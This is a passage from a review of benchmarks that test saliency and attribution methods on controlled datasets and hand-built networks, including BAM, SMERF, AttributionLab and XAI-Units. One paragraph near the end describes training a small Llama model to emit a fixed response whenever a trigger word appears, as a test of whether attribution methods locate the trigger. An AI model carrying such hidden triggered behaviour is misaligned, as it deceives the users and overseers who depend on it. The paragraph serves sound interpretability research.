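| Network | Integrated Gradients, planted shape | Integrated Gradients, well-connected nodes | CAM, planted shape | CAM, well-connected nodes |
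|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GIN | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| GC | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

CAM scores each node by its contribution to the output. With GESN, both methods get mediocre results when judged against the planted answer, the shapes, but perfect results when judged against the average. With GIN, both methods match the shapes better than the average. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the average and that GIN and GC learned the shapes, although GC's scores on this dataset fit the average better.

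This reasoning is partly circular, because it relies on explanations to work out what each network had learned. On two of the other datasets, Integrated Gradients matched the well-connected nodes perfectly for GIN too, so this method may favour such nodes whatever the network does. A direct test would be to add one connection to the random part of a ring graph. The average would rise to 2.08 with no house present, and a network that uses the average should output "house".

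### One picture, two networks

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, found a way to test heatmaps without knowing exactly which pixels a network uses. To build their benchmark, BAM, they cut ten kinds of object out of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures for every pairing. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A dog pasted into a bedroom should affect the first network's output much more than the second's.

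They confirmed this by removing parts of the pictures:

| Picture | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object removed | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Scene replaced with grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

In BAM, each object appears equally often in every scene, so the object carries no information about the scene label. Removing part of the image then tests whether each network depends on the part it should. With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. BAM doesn't establish which pixels of an object the object network uses, so it can't be used to score the details of a heatmap.

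Yang and Kim used three measures:

- **Model contrast:** The average importance of the object's pixels for the object network, minus their average importance for the scene network. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the contrast is 0.4. An edge detector gets 0 because it produces the same map for both.
- **Input dependence:** The percentage of pictures where the scene network's heatmap gives an area less importance when it contains the pasted object than when it shows the original scene. Choosing areas at random gives about 50%.
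- **Input independence:** The percentage of pictures where adding a dog-like patch that leaves the network's output almost unchanged also leaves the area's importance within 10% of what it was.

Grad-CAM did well on all three measures. The plain gradient did well on the second and third but had low contrast between the two networks. Guided Backprop's heatmaps changed little from one network to the other. TCAV, which tests whether a network's output is sensitive to a direction for a concept such as "dog", had the highest contrast. The other two measures don't apply to TCAV because it doesn't produce a heatmap.

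The third measure is the least convincing. To make the patch, Yang and Kim searched for the largest change that would barely affect the output. One half of such a patch might add 3 to a score while the other half subtracts 3. Their heatmaps showed only positive importance, so an accurate one would highlight the first half and be penalized for it. Most methods gave the patch much more importance in over 80% of pictures, but some of that importance may have been correct.

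Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks, with a dog in every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forest images always had a dog. When the dog was in one to six classes, removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When it was in seven or more, removing it made almost no difference. Yang and Kim had expected the dog to matter less as it became more common, and it did, but its effect dropped abruptly rather than gradually. Without the removal test, they would have misjudged how much many of these networks relied on the dog.

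BAM uses real photographs, but pasting large objects into them at random places makes them somewhat less realistic. The networks may recognise an object partly from its cut-out edges, which ordinary photographs don't have.

### Choosing the network's rule

In BAM, a single region decides each answer. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) also tests more complicated reasoning. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses black pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. Each can contain a letter (A or B), a large white box of 10 × 10 pixels and a small one of 4 × 4. Any of these can be missing, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

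The researchers label each combination according to the rule they want the network to learn. A simple rule is "1 if the large box is present". One of the complex rules is:

- If the large box is present, answer 1 if the small box is there too and 0 if it isn't.
- If the large box is missing, answer 1 for a B and 0 for an A.

Training on so many combinations prevents the ambiguity in the square and dot example. The researchers also test the network on new pictures of each combination the rule covers. Since some combinations differ by only one object, near-perfect accuracy shows that adding or removing an object changes the network's answer only when it should under the rule.

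The study tested more than ten methods on two simple rules and five complex ones. A method passed if over half of its attribution was on the objects that decided the answer. With the simple rules, most methods passed on average. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of a picture), Guided Backprop and a close variant of Guided Backprop. Even the better methods put less attribution on the right object when the picture also contained irrelevant ones.

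Every method did worse with the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, only just passed on average. Grad-CAM and a neural-network version of SHAP fell further. With one exception, no method passed for every combination of objects under any complex rule. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object in the sample pictures, whatever the rule, so a person could not have worked out from its heatmaps which rule the network used.

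The pattern was similar in two larger network designs. When the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, scores fell further. In the worst cases, every method scored far below the pass mark, even with a simple rule.

The combinations are a good check, but they don't fully determine what the network computes. The large box has 100 white pixels and the small one has 16. If the letters have fewer than 84, a network could follow the simple rule about the large box by checking whether a picture has at least 100 white pixels. It would pass the test on all 12 combinations, but it would also be counting the white pixels in the letter and the small box. A heatmap that highlighted those objects would be accurate, but Kim and colleagues would score it lower. Nothing suggests that their networks did this, but adding a white blob of a different shape to the pictures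 would show whether they did.

Some of the expected answers are also debatable. When the large box is present but the small one isn't, the complex rule above gives 0 because the small box is missing. The mask contains the large box, but the missing box has no pixels to highlight.

### Setting the weights by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues remove the uncertainty about what the network learned by choosing every weight themselves instead of training it. Given patches of several colours, their main network identifies the colour that covers the most pixels.

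To do this, it has to recognise exact colours, which a computer stores as three whole numbers from 0 to 255. A few neurons can check whether a number x is above i, and two such checks can identify a single number N:

above(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals(x, N) = ReLU(above(x, N − 1) − above(x, N))

To detect the number 5, for example:

| x | Above 4? | Above 5? | Equal to 5? |
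|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network does this for a pixel's red, green and blue values, adds up the three results, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. The whole network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, roughly half as many as a small ordinary image classifier has.

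Every pixel in a coloured patch affects the count equally, and the background doesn't affect it. Pixels of the winning colour are evidence for the answer and pixels of the other colours are evidence against it, so the signs in the correct heatmap are also known. Zhang and colleagues compared heatmaps with the correct one using a version of the F1 score and set the pass mark at 0.5.

Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour (20, 20, 20), but failed when the baseline was black (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same. The neural-network version of SHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. LIME, which first divides a picture into regions, passed or failed depending on which program drew the regions. Grad-CAM passed when the researchers tested only positive contributions and blurred the correct answer to match the coarseness of its maps.

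They also used the network to examine removal tests, which many researchers rely on when they have no known answer. These tests insert, delete or alter pixels and assume that changes in the output reveal which pixels matter. But a trained network may react oddly to an altered picture simply because it has never seen anything like it. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues added parts that respond to unfamiliar colours and feed random signals into the count. They then measured how well three removal tests reproduced the true ranking of the methods, as a rank correlation:

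| Removal test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

In the second case, the insertion test was useless for ranking explanation methods. The size of the effect depends on how the researchers wired in the random signals, so these figures don't measure how unreliable such tests are for ordinary networks.

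Here the researchers know which pixels enter the calculation without having to check, but the network works less realistically. If a pixel's red value is off by one level out of 256, the pixel no longer counts. Training rarely produces such sharp detectors, and they are awkward for any method that relies on gradients. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they didn't test transformers.

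Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues extended the approach to hand-built vision transformers in *BEAM* (2027), presented at a conference in August 2026. They report that heatmaps highlighted all copies of an object when only some contributed to the output. The explanation methods also failed when a picture belonged to a class because a feature was absent, the same difficulty as with SMERF's missing box.

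### Small tests for single behaviours

A hand-built network that does one large job can show that an explanation method fails, but not why. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) borrows the unit test from software engineering, where programmers check each small piece of a program separately. Most of its tests pair a hand-built network with made-up tables of numbers. In one, the network adds up weighted inputs. In others, one input cancels another, one input changes another's weight, or a value of zero is informative.

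One test uses inputs that add the same amount to the score of every class. Such inputs can't change the class probabilities, so they should get no credit. Six of the seven methods had an error of zero, but DeepLIFT's averaged 62.9 because Captum, a popular software library, applied a correction step at the wrong point. Moving the step to the right point reduced the error to zero. On trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a test without hand-built networks would probably have missed the fault.

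The guarantee doesn't cover the benchmark's pictures and text, for which Lee, Wong and colleagues had to train the networks. In one set of pictures, every combination of shape and background appears equally often, so only the shape should matter. About 95% of the attribution fell on the shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer. They suggest that the transformer tends to focus less on local details. This experiment can't show whether the transformer actually uses the background more or the methods explain transformers less well.

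Even with hand-set weights, the correct scores depend on how the researchers chose to calculate them. They replaced inputs with a reference value, usually zero. A method that uses the same convention has an advantage when inputs interact, as in the energy example, where trips and distance are multiplied.

### Do the rankings carry over?

*XAI-Units* offers the most direct comparison, because its authors ran the same tests on hand-built networks and on ordinary ones trained for the same task. Average errors for two of the tests, where lower is better, were:

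| Method | Cancelling inputs, hand-built | Cancelling inputs, trained | Interacting inputs, hand-built | Interacting inputs, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley value, by sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME, standard | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
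| LIME, fewer inputs | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

In both tests, the rank correlation between the two kinds of network is about 0.5. KernelSHAP always ranks last, but the best method changes. For interacting inputs, gradient × input drops from joint first to second from last.

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy, controlled test will probably fail harder ones too, and Kim and colleagues regard SMERF's scores as a rough upper limit for real pictures. The results for cancelling inputs are a counterexample, because they show that a hand-built network can be harder to explain than a trained one. Integrated Gradients had nearly three times as much error on the hand-built networks as on the trained ones. Lee, Wong and colleagues suggest that this is because the hand-built network cancels inputs in a way that reduces the gradient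 to zero, while a trained network probably spreads the cancelling over several neurons.

The networks in the trained columns didn't learn the tasks perfectly, so the designed answer may be wrong for them, which was the original objection. Some of the extra error could therefore come from the networks rather than the explanation methods.

The text test gives a more encouraging result. The researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. All five methods ranked in the same order for both versions, with simple word removal first and Integrated Gradients last. But the share of attribution that word removal put on the trigger was 1.00 for the version that responded more reliably and 0.08 for the other. A low score may be correct in cases where the second version ignored the trigger.

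Rankings also differ between controlled tests. Grad-CAM was among the best methods on BAM and the worst on CLEVR-XAI. The objects in BAM are large, and its measures compare average importance over a region, so a coarse map can still score well. CLEVR-XAI has many small objects and measures how much of the heatmap falls outside them.

Graph networks show the same instability. Chaszczewicz describes a generator of artificial graphs that took criticisms by Faber and colleagues into account. The graph method SubgraphX did best on those graphs, but gradient methods did best on three real datasets. *GraphFramEx* (2022) used results from real datasets to recommend a method for each purpose. In its test on a new dataset, the best method was one it hadn't recommended for any purpose.

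Someone choosing a method for an ordinary network should therefore give little weight to its overall rank on a benchmark and more to the specific faults the benchmark reveals. Integrated Gradients, for example, depended heavily on its baseline in both CLEVR-XAI and *AttributionLab*, and the same problem could occur elsewhere whenever the background differs from the baseline.

### Checking a controlled test

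The network must first be accurate on new data, because a network that often gets the answer wrong can't be using the planted feature reliably. Researchers can also restrict the scoring to inputs the network gets right, as Yang and Kim did. But test data from the same program contain the same coincidences as the training data, so a network can score well by relying on those instead. For example, the graph networks that learned the average number of connections had perfect test scores.

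Interventions are more informative, especially when they separate features that normally occur together. In the square and dot example, this means showing the network pictures with only one of the shapes. It also helps to change an input into something the network has seen before. When Yang and Kim removed a pasted object, they restored the original photograph, so the scene network received an ordinary scene.

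These interventions test only features that the researchers have thought of. To find others, they can check whether a simple overall quantity, such as brightness or the number of connections, separates the classes. They can also remove the planted feature from the entire dataset and train a new network. If the new network still does better than guessing, the data contain another clue. *GInX-Eval* similarly uses retraining to check whether the supposed explanations of graphs are informative. Because retraining produces a different network, it tests the dataset, and researchers still need to run interventions on the network whose heatmaps they are scoring.

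A benchmark also needs baselines that ignore the network, like the edge detectors in the *XAI-TRIS* tests. For graphs, one such baseline is PageRank, which ranks nodes by how well connected they are. Chaszczewicz reports that in the *GraphFramEx* experiments, simple baselines like this almost always beat the specialised methods on the older planted-shape datasets. A high score on those datasets is therefore poor evidence that a method explains anything about the network.

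Finally, researchers should train several networks from different random starting weights. In *XAI-Units*, the error of the sampled Shapley value on trained networks with interacting inputs averaged 0.074 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.067, so a single run could easily have given a misleading figure. The networks can also learn different features. If ten of twenty networks use the square and ten use the dot, no single mask is right for all of them. The researchers would have to find out which shape each network uses and score its heatmaps against that shape alone.
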